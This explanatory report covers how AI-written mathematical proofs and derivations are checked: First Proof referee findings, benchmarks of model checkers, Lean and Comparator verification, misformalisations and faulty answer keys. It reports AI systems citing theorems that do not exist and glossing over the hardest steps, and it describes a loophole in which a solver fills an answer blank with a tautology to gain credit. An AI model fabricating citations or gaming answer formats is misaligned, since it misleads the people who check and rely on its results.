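Limit and coefficient derivations tend to fail in a few places, one of which is the exchange of a limit with a sum or an integral. For example, a(n) is the sum of e^(−n) · n^k/k! for k from 0 to n. For any fixed k, the term tends to 0 as n grows, so a solver who takes the limit of each term and adds the results gets 0 instead of the correct limit, 1/2.

The same exchange works for (1 + 1/n)^n. The k-th term of its binomial expansion tends to 1/k!, and the sum of these limits is e, the correct answer. The dominated convergence theorem permits the exchange because the k-th term is at most 1/k! for every n, and these bounds have a finite sum. The theorem does not apply to a(n), because its k-th term reaches about 1/√(2πk) when n = k, and the sum of those values is infinite. A checker who sees a limit moved inside a sum should look for bounds on the terms that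 hold for every n and have a finite sum.

Error terms also need care when a variable grows along with n. For every fixed x, (1 + x/n)^n tends to e^x. But if a later step sets x = √n, the ratio of the two expressions tends to e^(−1/2), about 0.607, instead of 1. An error estimate is uniform if one bound covers every value of x that the derivation uses. The notation O(1/n), which means "at most a constant times 1/n", doesn't show whether an estimate is uniform, because the constant may depend on x.

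A solver can also drop terms that are individually tiny but matter in total. The normal distribution approximates each Poisson probability in a(n) with an error of order 1/n, which is much smaller than c/√n for large n. But roughly √n of the probabilities contribute appreciably, so their errors can add up to order 1/√n, and here they do. Adding the normal approximations gives a coefficient of 0.199, the same wrong value as the symmetry argument, and the dropped errors account for the missing 0.066.

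Solvers often get signs and normalisation wrong when they reuse a formula. For example, the published expansion for "less than n" has a coefficient of −1/(3√(2π)). A solver who uses it for a question about "at most n" gets both the sign and the size of the coefficient wrong.

A derivation can also go wrong when comparing coefficients. If two polynomials are equal for every x, their coefficients match, but equality at one point is not enough. For example, x² and 2x − 1 are equal at x = 1. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an olympiad solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro established an equality at a single point and then matched coefficients. Human annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, a model used as a checker, accepted it.

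### First Proof's second batch

The most detailed public record of experts checking AI derivations comes from First Proof. In February 2026, the organisers published a first batch of ten research problems and let anyone try them, without formal grading. Some of the solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. For the second batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees. Nature described the second batch as the first test to combine research-level problems, no overlap with training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

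*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians supplied from their own research, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. In preliminary tests with a 30-minute limit, several strong models failed on all ten. The organisers then ran four systems for up to 24 hours each with no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses (programs that call models many times) built by academic teams: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus), Moonshot (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton). ProofCouncil lost one solution to a technical fault, which left 39 solutions in total.

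Thirty experts met at Harvard for two days in June to grade them. The solutions carried randomly chosen animal names, so the referees did not know which system had written which. Two or three referees read each solution, and an editorial board turned their reports into one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Errors that are easy to correct, or poor citations or writing | 12 |
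| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clearly salvageable strategy | 19 |

Referees who hesitated between minor and major revisions were to choose minor if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the error and that nobody would need to review the correction.

The first two verdicts counted as a pass. Seventeen solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil had six passes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Moonshot had five each, and Momus, whose run had technical faults, had one.

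### Where the referees found the faults

The referees repeatedly noticed that the systems wrote out routine parts in great detail and passed over the hardest steps. On Problem 8, about geometric objects called tropical linear spaces, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote clearly and at length about the easy material, but at the crucial step it gave one vague paragraph, an appeal to standard arguments and several irrelevant citations.

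ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem cited as known a statement that does not appear in the literature. One of its two citations proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a long time trying to prove the statement. They thought that it was probably true but that a proof would take substantial work, and the solution was rejected after some debate. Judging a gap can take longer than finding an invalid step, because the checker has to estimate how hard the gap would be to fill.

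Problem 3, which resembles the a(n) example, concerns the probability that a weighted sum of independent variables, each equal to 0 or 1, is at least its mean. Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each based their proof on two lemmas, citing sources that do not contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas. One of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply a form of a conjecture that is still open. The rest of ChatGPT's argument appeared to be correct, so a checker who accepted the citations would have found little to object to.

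On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. On the same problem, Momus stated two false inequalities that a referee could refute by scaling. Multiplying every length by t multiplies one side by t⁴ and the other by t⁵, so the inequalities cannot hold at every scale. This test takes a minute and works on many formulas with physical or geometric quantities.

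Other errors take a specialist to find. For Problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had to show that a random process has at most one long-run distribution. It treated a cited result as true everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning outside a set of measure zero. That difference was the main difficulty of the problem. The organisers noted that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error.

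Problem 9 asked what certain coefficients in an algebraic expansion count. ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave three different correct interpretations, none of which matched the authors' own. Comparing them with a single reference answer would have helped little, so the referees had to follow the proofs.

### The third batch

First Proof published the results of its third batch on 14 October 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems. ProofCouncil, which now used GPT-6 Astra among other models, solved nine. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system.

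The referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and solutions scoring 0.5 or above counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results for the other three systems. MerLean, another harness, solved four problems. Anthropic's Siege, which used Claude Opus 5.5, solved three, and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

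The organisers introduced the negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Siege withheld five solutions and scored zero on each. Withholding doubtful proofs saves a checker from spending hours refuting them.

Citations were still a weakness. The referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, compared with seven for ProofCouncil. A proof with a missing citation can still be correct, but it takes longer to check because the reader has to find out where the borrowed result comes from and what conditions it requires.

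### How well models check derivations

Language models can do some of this checking, but they sometimes accept flawed work (a false pass) or reject sound work (a false fail).

Pandit and colleagues measured both on individual steps. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Human annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. They marked 780 steps as wrong, including any that depended on an earlier mistake.

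The team then gave the same job to 29 models. GPT-5 did best, with an average accuracy of 87% across correct and incorrect steps. When it had to name the first wrong step, or say that there was none, its average fell to 71%. Asking it to label every step in turn and taking the first one it marked wrong raised this to 77%. The weakest models accepted almost everything, so they rarely rejected correct work but caught hardly any errors.

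Longer reasoning helped the open-weight models considerably. For gpt-oss-20b, one slow check was much better than one quick check, but a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks hardly helped.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on VerifierBench, a part of *AdvancedMathBench* with 888 model-written proofs for university and doctoral examination problems. Experts read every proof to the end because the first error is often a slip that a reader can repair, while the fatal error comes later.

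GPT-5.5 at its highest setting correctly rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% when the team also required its reasons to agree with the experts'. When it rejected a valid proof, it was almost always because it was too strict, treating customary omissions, equivalent wording or harmless choices of notation as real errors. Claude Opus 4.8 was too lenient and accepted most of the invalid proofs. The team had selected proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so these rates are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs.

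Kong and colleagues also trained their own checker on expert annotations. It runs eight times on each proof and accepts the proof only if every run does. Unlike a majority vote, this rule rejects a proof even if only one run finds an error. On 94 proofs not used in its training, the rule raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81% to 79%.

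A checker can also misjudge a derivation because it is unusual. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, gave three small open-weight models solutions to equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The models accepted 92% to 98% of the valid derivations that followed the usual steps, but rejected 76% to 85% of those that took a valid detour, such as doubling both sides first. The models correctly identified the first error, or its absence, in only 14% to 24% of the unusual derivations. Stronger frontier models would probably do much better on equations this simple, but a checker that relies on familiar patterns may still reject a new derivation of a coefficient because it is unfamiliar.

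The newest measurements come from a contest on questions close to those in this report. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants were asked to prove eight formulas involving constants such as π and e. Anyone could confirm the formulas numerically, and the organisers had unpublished proofs of all of them. Participants, most or all of whom used AI, submitted 137 proofs. Human graders judged 54 correct, 30 partly correct and 53 seriously flawed, so most of the proofs were incomplete or wrong even though the formulas were true.

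Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna then graded the same proofs. Together they passed about 12% of the proofs that the human graders had not judged correct, and failed 28% of the proofs that the human graders had judged correct. When the models first wrote summaries of each proof and its supporting code, false passes fell to 8%, but false fails rose to 36%.

| Checker | Material | Sound work rejected | Flawed work accepted |
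|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | VerifierBench proofs | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | VerifierBench proofs | 4% | 62% |
| Kong and colleagues' checker, eight runs | 94 VerifierBench proofs | 21% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna together | Proofs of formulas for constants | 28% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Unusual solutions of linear equations | 76% | 28% |

The rows cover different material, so they can't be used to rank the models. None of these tests used GPT-6 Astra as a checker. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, which is indirect evidence that checking still helps at that level. But ProofCouncil cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra, and the extra money paid for more attempts as well as checks.

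The reliability of a checker's verdict depends on how often the solver is right. If half of a model's derivations are sound and the checker has GPT-5.5's rates from the table, a derivation it accepts has a 75% chance of being sound. If 90% are sound, that chance rises to 96%, but 72% of the derivations it rejects are sound too. With a strong solver, a rejection is therefore mainly a reason to look at the step the checker flagged.

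### Human checkers and model checkers

Human experts are much slower and more expensive than model checkers. The thirty referees of the second batch spent about 60 working days on 39 solutions, about a day and a half each. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced its ten solutions for $117 in total. Sorani and colleagues did their work, including summaries and verdicts for the whole contest, with Claude on a $100-a-month subscription over three months.

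The difference matters more as the volume of AI mathematics grows. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in one day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete machine-checked proof. Checking the other 216 or so at the pace of the First Proof referees would take about 330 days of experts' time. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

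It is harder to compare how many errors people and models miss. For the linear equations in the last row of the table, an exact-arithmetic program supplied the correct labels. The error rates in the other rows are measured against human verdicts, so they cannot reveal human mistakes. If a model finds a real error that the expert overlooked, it counts as a false fail. In the Ramanujan Challenge, only one person graded each part of a submission. The graders also read AI summaries and used OpenAI's Codex while grading, so their verdicts were not fully independent of AI.

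Experts disagree and make mistakes. First Proof referees sometimes gave the same solution different grades, and the physicists who supplied problems for TheoPhysEval had made errors in their own solutions. But First Proof's referees also recognised that a cited theorem did not exist, constructed a counterexample to a false lemma, and judged whether a gap was routine or a research problem in itself. Tests of AI models as checkers hardly measure these skills.

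A practical approach is to have several model runs look for objections first, then have an expert examine them. The expert should also check the hardest steps, even where the models raised no objection, because models miss some fatal errors.

### Every step, or the steps that carry the result

Some researchers hold that a checker must examine every step. A proof fails if any step it depends on is wrong, and the error can be as small as writing "everywhere" instead of "almost everywhere". Checkers also can't easily tell in advance which steps matter. For example, the false claim that the Poisson distribution is symmetric doesn't affect the limit of a(n), but it makes the coefficient wrong.

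However, time is limited, and many steps don't affect the result. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined, most of the false steps behind correct answers were harmless. A system may also verify many facts that it never uses. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a run in which Pharos, a harness that used GPT-6 Astra, found a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry. Pharos verified 273 separate facts during the run, but the final proof uses only four. Those four could not be identified beforehand, but a person reading the finished proof can ignore the other 269.

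The First Proof results are also a reason to check some steps more closely than others. If models write out the routine parts carefully and pass over the difficult ones, a checker who gives every line equal time spends most of it where errors are least likely. It is usually best to start with the step that seems most crucial to the solution, especially if the solver has only cited a source for it or called it standard.

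How much to check beyond that depends on how the answer will be used. If other mathematicians will build on a proof, someone should check everything it relies on. For a single coefficient, a checker can work backwards from the answer to see how accurate each ingredient has to be. The value of c depends on the limit of θ_n and the leading term of Stirling's formula. The next corrections, 4/(135n) in θ_n and a factor of 1 − 1/(12n) from Stirling's formula, affect a(n) only at order 1/n^(3/2). A mistake in either would leave c unchanged, so the checker should focus on the claim that θ_n tends to 1/3. If the question asked for the coefficient of 1/n^(3/2), which is −23/(270√(2π)), both corrections would need checking too.

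## What a formal proof settles and what it leaves open

A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a program to check every inference. The program does the checking that the First Proof referees did by reading, and it never skips a hard step or accepts a citation to a theorem that doesn't exist. However, it checks the proof of only one exact statement, and someone has to make sure that this is the statement people care about.

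### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the language that most current AI work on formal proof uses. Its users share a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. With that library, the claim that a(n) tends to 1/2 looks like this:

```
noncomputable def a (n : ℕ) : ℝ :=
  Real.exp (-(n : ℝ)) *
    ∑ k ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), (n : ℝ) ^ k / (k.factorial : ℝ)

theorem a_limit : Filter.Tendsto a Filter.atTop (nhds (1 / 2)) := by
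  sorry
```

The first three lines define a(n), where `Finset.range (n + 1)` is the set of whole numbers from 0 to n. The theorem is the claim about the limit, and `sorry` marks where the proof is missing.

A finished proof is an expression, called a proof term, that Lean can match against the statement. A very short one shows the idea:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
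```

Here P and Q are any two statements, and h is a proof of "P and Q". Since h.1 proves P and h.2 proves Q, the pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ proves "Q and P". Lean would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ as a proof of "Q and P" because its first part proves P instead of Q.

The term for a_limit would be far longer, and nobody would write it by hand. People and models instead write tactics, commands such as "simplify this expression", that build the term. A small program called the kernel then checks it. According to Lean's language reference, the kernel does nothing else, so a faulty tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says the same of any other program that produces proofs. The kernel therefore checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it.

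A proof may also use axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one makes equivalent objects equal in a quotient, and one is a form of the axiom of choice. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. If the proof of the theorem, or of any result it relies on, is unfinished, the list includes an extra axiom.

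### What still has to be trusted

For proofs from an untrusted source, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, Lean's language reference recommends a stricter checker called Comparator. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, maintains it. A trusted person first writes a file that contains the statement without a proof, and the solver submits a second file with the proof. As the documentation for Lean's *Comparator* sets out, the submission has to meet three requirements:

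- It proves the identical statement, including every definition the statement depends on.
- It uses only the permitted axioms.
- The whole proof passes a fresh replay through the kernel.

A user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which it compiles the submission. In a footnote to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that Lean contains bugs, but expects them to cause false passes only very rarely.

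A second kernel reduces this risk further. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative to Lean's own kernel. The new kernel could check all of Mathlib but ran 20% to 50% slower. Comparator can now run several independently written kernels on the same proof, so a bug matters only if it affects all of them. Running more kernels does not check the statement, which is the same for each one. According to the language reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

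If the formal statement expresses the intended claim, an accepted proof settles questions that computed values leave open. A proof that a(n) tends to 1/2 shows that the limit exists and rules out every other value, since a sequence of real numbers has at most one limit. In the coin-tossing example, r(n) stays very close to 1.3327, but nobody could prove in Lean that it tends to that number, because r(n) has no limit.

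The absence of a proof is much weaker evidence than a proof. If a model fails to prove that its value is correct, the value may be wrong, or the proof may be too hard for the model. A proof that the value is wrong would settle the question.

### Turning a value into a statement

Lean can check a statement, but not a question such as "What is the limit of a(n)?" A user who already has a model's answer can turn it into a statement, such as "√n · (a(n) − 1/2) tends to 2/(3√(2π))", and ask for a proof. A benchmark can't do this, because the statement would reveal the answer.

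*Formal Conjectures*, a collection of 7,559 Lean statements run by Google DeepMind, deals with this by leaving two blanks. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, describe the format. For the limit of a(n) it would look like this:

```
def a_limit.answer : ℝ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem a_limit :
    Filter.Tendsto a Filter.atTop (nhds a_limit.answer) := by
  sorry
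```

The solver replaces the first `sorry` with a value and the second with a proof that the value is correct.

This leaves a loophole, because a solver could define the answer as "the limit of a(n)". The proof would then only have to show that a limit exists, which follows because a(n) keeps falling but never drops below 0. Lean would accept the proof, and it would be correct, but nobody would learn from it that the limit is 1/2. Comparator's documentation gives a yes-or-no example, in which a solver asked whether the Riemann hypothesis holds gives the hypothesis itself as the answer.

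Lean cannot reject "the limit of a(n)" as an answer, because it is the same number as 1/2. Whether it counts as an answer depends on what the questioner wanted to know. Lean's documentation for Comparator therefore calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the solver fills in a definition. Firsching and colleagues likewise leave this judgement to mathematicians or to AI systems capable of it.

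A whole-number answer is easy to check because a benchmark can require it to be written in digits. A closed-form answer needs a rule about which functions and operations are allowed. HorizonMath has such a rule and rejects submissions that only integrate numerically.

The blank also needs a declared type, meaning the kind of number it may hold. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of asking for the value of 1/2 · 2. Without a declared type, a solver could prove that the answer is 0 or that it is 1, because Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers, which makes 1/2 equal 0. Declaring in advance that the answer is a rational number leaves only 1.

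### One question, three conjectures

In FrontierMath Erdős, a model only has to prove or disprove each conjecture, so there are no answers to fill in. Comparator checks the result. This format didn't suit the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number.

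If three conjectures each give a different candidate answer, a proof of one would disprove the other two. A disproof of one would also count as a resolved conjecture, but it would leave two candidates. The method also depends on having a short list that is certain to include the right answer, and nobody starts with such a list for the coefficient of a(n). A user whose runs gave both 0.199 and 0.266 could write a conjecture for each closed form, but both might be false.

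At the launch in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by resolving two conjectures within the limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Resolving them cost $218 and $247. The other four systems, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Anthropic, scored 0%.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's page for the benchmark listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems. Many came from the large set of results that OpenAI released that month and described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The page counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so the total is not a score for any model. It does show that methods available two months after the launch could solve at least a quarter of the problems.

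The launch scores also combine two abilities, finding an argument and writing it in Lean. A model that found a correct argument but used up its budget before finishing the Lean version scored the same as one that could not start the problem.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A formal proof can be correct and still mislead if there is a small slip in the definition of a(n). `Finset.range n` stops at n − 1, so typing it instead of `Finset.range (n + 1)` would define a(n) as the probability that a Poisson variable is less than n. The limit would still provably be 1/2, but the coefficient would be −1/(3√(2π)) instead of 2/(3√(2π)), and Lean would accept a proof of the wrong coefficient.

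A formal statement that fails to match its intended meaning is a misformalisation. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* had corrected 291 of them by the time of the current paper:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The formal statement misrepresents the text, for example by omitting a condition | 140 |
| The writer overlooked how Lean defines an object or operation | 103 |
| The text relies on an unstated convention | 23 |
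| The problem changed as people repeated it in print | 15 |
| The writer misjudged how Lean reads the notation | 9 |
| The original problem contains a mathematical error | 1 |

One of the cases is Erdős problem 1054, the question of whether the limit superior of f(n)/n is infinite for a particular function f. This would mean that the ratio exceeds any given bound for infinitely many n. In the first Lean version, a misplaced closing bracket changed the question to whether f(n)/n is itself infinite for infinitely many n. The answer to that is trivially no, because the ratio is finite for every n.

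In another case, a contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for each power of x, and those above the degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition.

The only mathematical error was in problem 728. Its original wording asked for numbers a, b and n such that a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)! and a + b is greater than n + C log n. Both a and b also had to exceed εn, for a given positive ε. If ε is less than 1, the problem is trivial because a = b = n meets these conditions once n is large enough. The corrected version also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, which rules out a = b = n when n is large.

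These counts don't measure how often a misformalisation leads to a false pass. An audit of 100 statements from an early release found 14 that did not match their source, a figure it gives as a lower bound. Of those 14, seven were valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only on those three could a model have received credit for proving less than the original claim.

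Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* check new definitions by proving simple facts about them, and such test and support statements make up over a third of the collection. A suitable test for a(n) is to prove that a(1) equals 2/e, because the version with `Finset.range n` gives 1/e. The project also runs AI provers on its open problems, and people inspect any solutions, since an unexpectedly easy proof often exposes a faulty statement.

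It also helps if the statement was written before the solution. When OpenAI formalised its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, it used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes, so nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit the proof. Tao warns that the danger of proving a claim on a technicality is greatest when an AI system also wrote the statement. In FrontierMath Erdős, 50 statements came from *Formal Conjectures* and AI drafted the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, and Epoch AI was seeking further expert review because it could not rule out errors.

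Readers who don't know Lean can't easily make these checks themselves. In August 2026 Tao announced *Palomar*, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics, partly for this reason.

### The cost of formalising

Until recently, the usual objection to formal proof was the labour it took. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) gives the old rule of thumb as forty hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook. A research paper can take much longer because it may cite results that nobody has yet added to the formal library. OpenAI's proof about the Erdős unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines derive one deep theorem that the prose version could cite.

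Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, described translation into Lean as the safer way to check AI proofs. But the article reported that only a narrow range of mathematics could be translated, which still seemed a serious limit in May 2026.

The change since then has been rapid. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao wrote in June that AI was finishing almost every formalisation task in one of his number theory projects within hours, when skilled volunteers had needed weeks for the same kind of task shortly before. OpenAI then took 17 hours to verify its 166-page Navier–Stokes paper in Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, assuming that a page of research takes twenty times as long to formalise as a page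 of a textbook. This compares human working hours with elapsed time on computers, so it is a poor guide to the money saved.

*AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) introduced 341 tasks in which a model receives an ordinary proof and a Lean statement that mathematicians have audited, and has to write the Lean proof. Success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether the model could build the missing definitions and lemmas. The testing company Vals AI uses 56 of the harder tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 49 of them, and GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 solved 48 each (Faisal, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*).

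The task that only GPT-6.2 Astra solved was a 2006 theorem by Agata Smoktunowicz about how fast certain algebras can grow. Her proof is six pages long. The model found a route that avoided three theorems missing from the library. *GPT-6.2 Astra liefert Lean-Beweis für ein Mathe-Theorem* (Schock, 2026) gives the cost as about $21.58, which is less than $4 a page. Under the old rule of thumb, the work might have taken a specialist weeks.

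Lean helps a model write a formal proof, since the model can submit a draft, read the error messages and try again. On 100 *Formal Conjectures* statements with known proofs, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 38.6% without running Lean and on 68% with access to Lean's tools.

Formalisation is still far from automatic. Of the 2,923 solved research problems in *Formal Conjectures*, 1,234 have a recorded formal proof, and more than half of OpenAI's 372 October results lacked a complete one. For a coefficient such as c, a numerical test costs almost nothing and will catch most wrong values, so it makes sense to run one first. A Lean proof is then affordable at late 2026 prices for a value that others will build on, provided the library contains most of what the proof needs.

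### Correct proofs that nobody understands yet

Some mathematicians object that a checked proof can fail to help people understand the mathematics. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Castelvecchi that the goal of mathematics is to understand, and that he doesn't want AI "just outputting stuff and saying 'Yes, the theorem is true'". GPT-6 Astra's solutions to the Erdős problems illustrate his concern. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that all five are correct, but they write that mathematicians have not yet "digested" them, and that properly understanding the hardest one will take some time.

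A formal theorem can also state less than its proof shows. One of the five solutions disproves a conjecture about colouring infinite graphs by showing that a slowly growing function with a certain property exists. The argument appears to work for a specific function, roughly log n / log log n, but the Lean statement is only that such a function exists. Anyone who wants the growth rate has to get it from the argument, and Lean has not certified that rate.

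One reply is that people can study a proof after a machine has checked it. Knowing that the proof is correct, they can concentrate on its ideas instead of looking for errors. While trying to understand the solution to Erdős problem 1, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. The proof of problem 548 turned out to be short and elegant. By November 2026 this kind of work was common enough that Quanta Magazine ran the headline "Mathematicians race to simplify AI proofs".

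*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) compares formal proofs with computer programs. People rely on neural networks that beat grandmasters at chess, although nobody can explain the moves from the numbers inside the network. A Lean proof fits the formal definition of proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago, whether or not anyone can follow the proof. But mathematicians have never written their papers as formal proofs, and they expect a proof to teach them something.

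The objection matters little to a physicist who needs c for a calculation and can use the value without knowing why θ_n tends to 1/3. It matters more to a mathematician who wants the corresponding coefficient for another distribution, because that requires knowing where the 1/3 comes from. The mathematician may learn more from half a page on Ramanujan's identity than from thousands of lines of Lean.

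## Errors in the answer key and in the comparison with it

Most benchmarks compare the model's final answer with a reference answer instead of requiring a formal proof. Somebody had to calculate that reference answer, and until someone else derives it again, it deserves no more trust than any other unchecked result. If a physicist had written a benchmark question about the electron's second coefficient in 1955, the answer key would have been Karplus and Kroll's −2.973, and a solver who gave the correct value, −0.328, would have scored 0.

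### Four reasons for a mismatch

When a model's answer differs from the key, the model may be wrong, but so may the key. The question may also be ill-posed, meaning that it doesn't determine a single answer, or the grader may have failed to see that the two answers are equal. The coefficient c of a(n) can illustrate all four cases:

| Cause | Key | Model's answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
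| Model error | 2/(3√(2π)) | 1/(2√(2π)) | The model assumed that the Poisson distribution is symmetric |
| Wrong key | −1/(3√(2π)) | 2/(3√(2π)) | The question's author used the expansion for "less than n" instead of "at most n" |
| Ill-posed question | 2/3 | 2/(3√(2π)) | The question asks for the coefficient of the first correction to 1/2, but not whether to expand in 1/√(2πn) or 1/√n |
| Grader error | √2/(3√π) | 2/(3√(2π)) | The answers are equal, but the grader compares them character by character |

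The model scores 0 every time. Finding the cause takes at least as much work as answering the question, because someone has to read the question closely, derive the answer and compare the two expressions.

An answer can match the key and still be wrong. If the key and the model's answer both rest on a mistaken assumption of symmetry, both will be 1/(2√(2π)), and the benchmark will count the wrong answer as correct. Such errors are harder to discover because people usually investigate only mismatches.

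### How many questions were faulty

Epoch AI's early estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath were far too low. At the benchmark's release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity or a fault in the answer key or checking script. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and assumed a 10% error rate to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid.

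Human review followed, and the corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Every model's score rose, but the ranking stayed similar.

The errors had also affected Epoch AI's view of what models could do. In October 2025 it pooled more than a hundred runs of various models and found that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had been solved at least once. It estimated that further runs would raise this to no more than 70%. After allowing 10% for faulty problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach. The later review led to changes in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers (43%), so some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have had wrong keys.

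The best single run at that time scored 29%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems in June 2026. Models certainly improved in between, but part of the difference comes from the corrections.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (*HLE-Verified*, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts first judged each question, its final answer and its reference solution separately. Several models then made eight attempts at each question to test whether they could reproduce the answer in the key. The team's own experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed without changes.

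Another 1,143 questions were faulty but repairable. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the project's own experts chose between them or combined them. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or the answer depended on unusual assumptions.

Some of the 1,143 repaired questions needed changes only to the explanation, which graders don't use, so not all of them had wrong keys. Of the defects in the answers themselves, 89% in mathematics and 80% in physics were incorrect answers rather than vague, incomplete or badly formatted ones.

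One physics question concerned an exciton, an electron bound to the gap that another electron has left behind. The original solution confused three energies and gave a negative Rydberg energy, which sets the scale of the binding energies and must be positive. The corrected value is 0.5 eV, with binding energies of 2 eV for the first level and 0.08 eV for the third. A reader can check these figures against the standard formula for a two-dimensional exciton, in which the binding energy of level n is the Rydberg energy divided by (n − 1/2)².

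GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer key had changed, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on all text-only questions.

### The Yale physics audit

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a team based mainly at Yale, published the largest audit of physics benchmarks. Faculty members and graduate researchers examined questions from six benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. They labeled both wrong answer keys and ill-posed questions "benchmark error".

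| Benchmark | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |

The reviewers recorded a benchmark error whenever a question or its key was faulty, even if the model's answer was also wrong. The small numbers in the last column therefore do not mean that the model was right in every other case.

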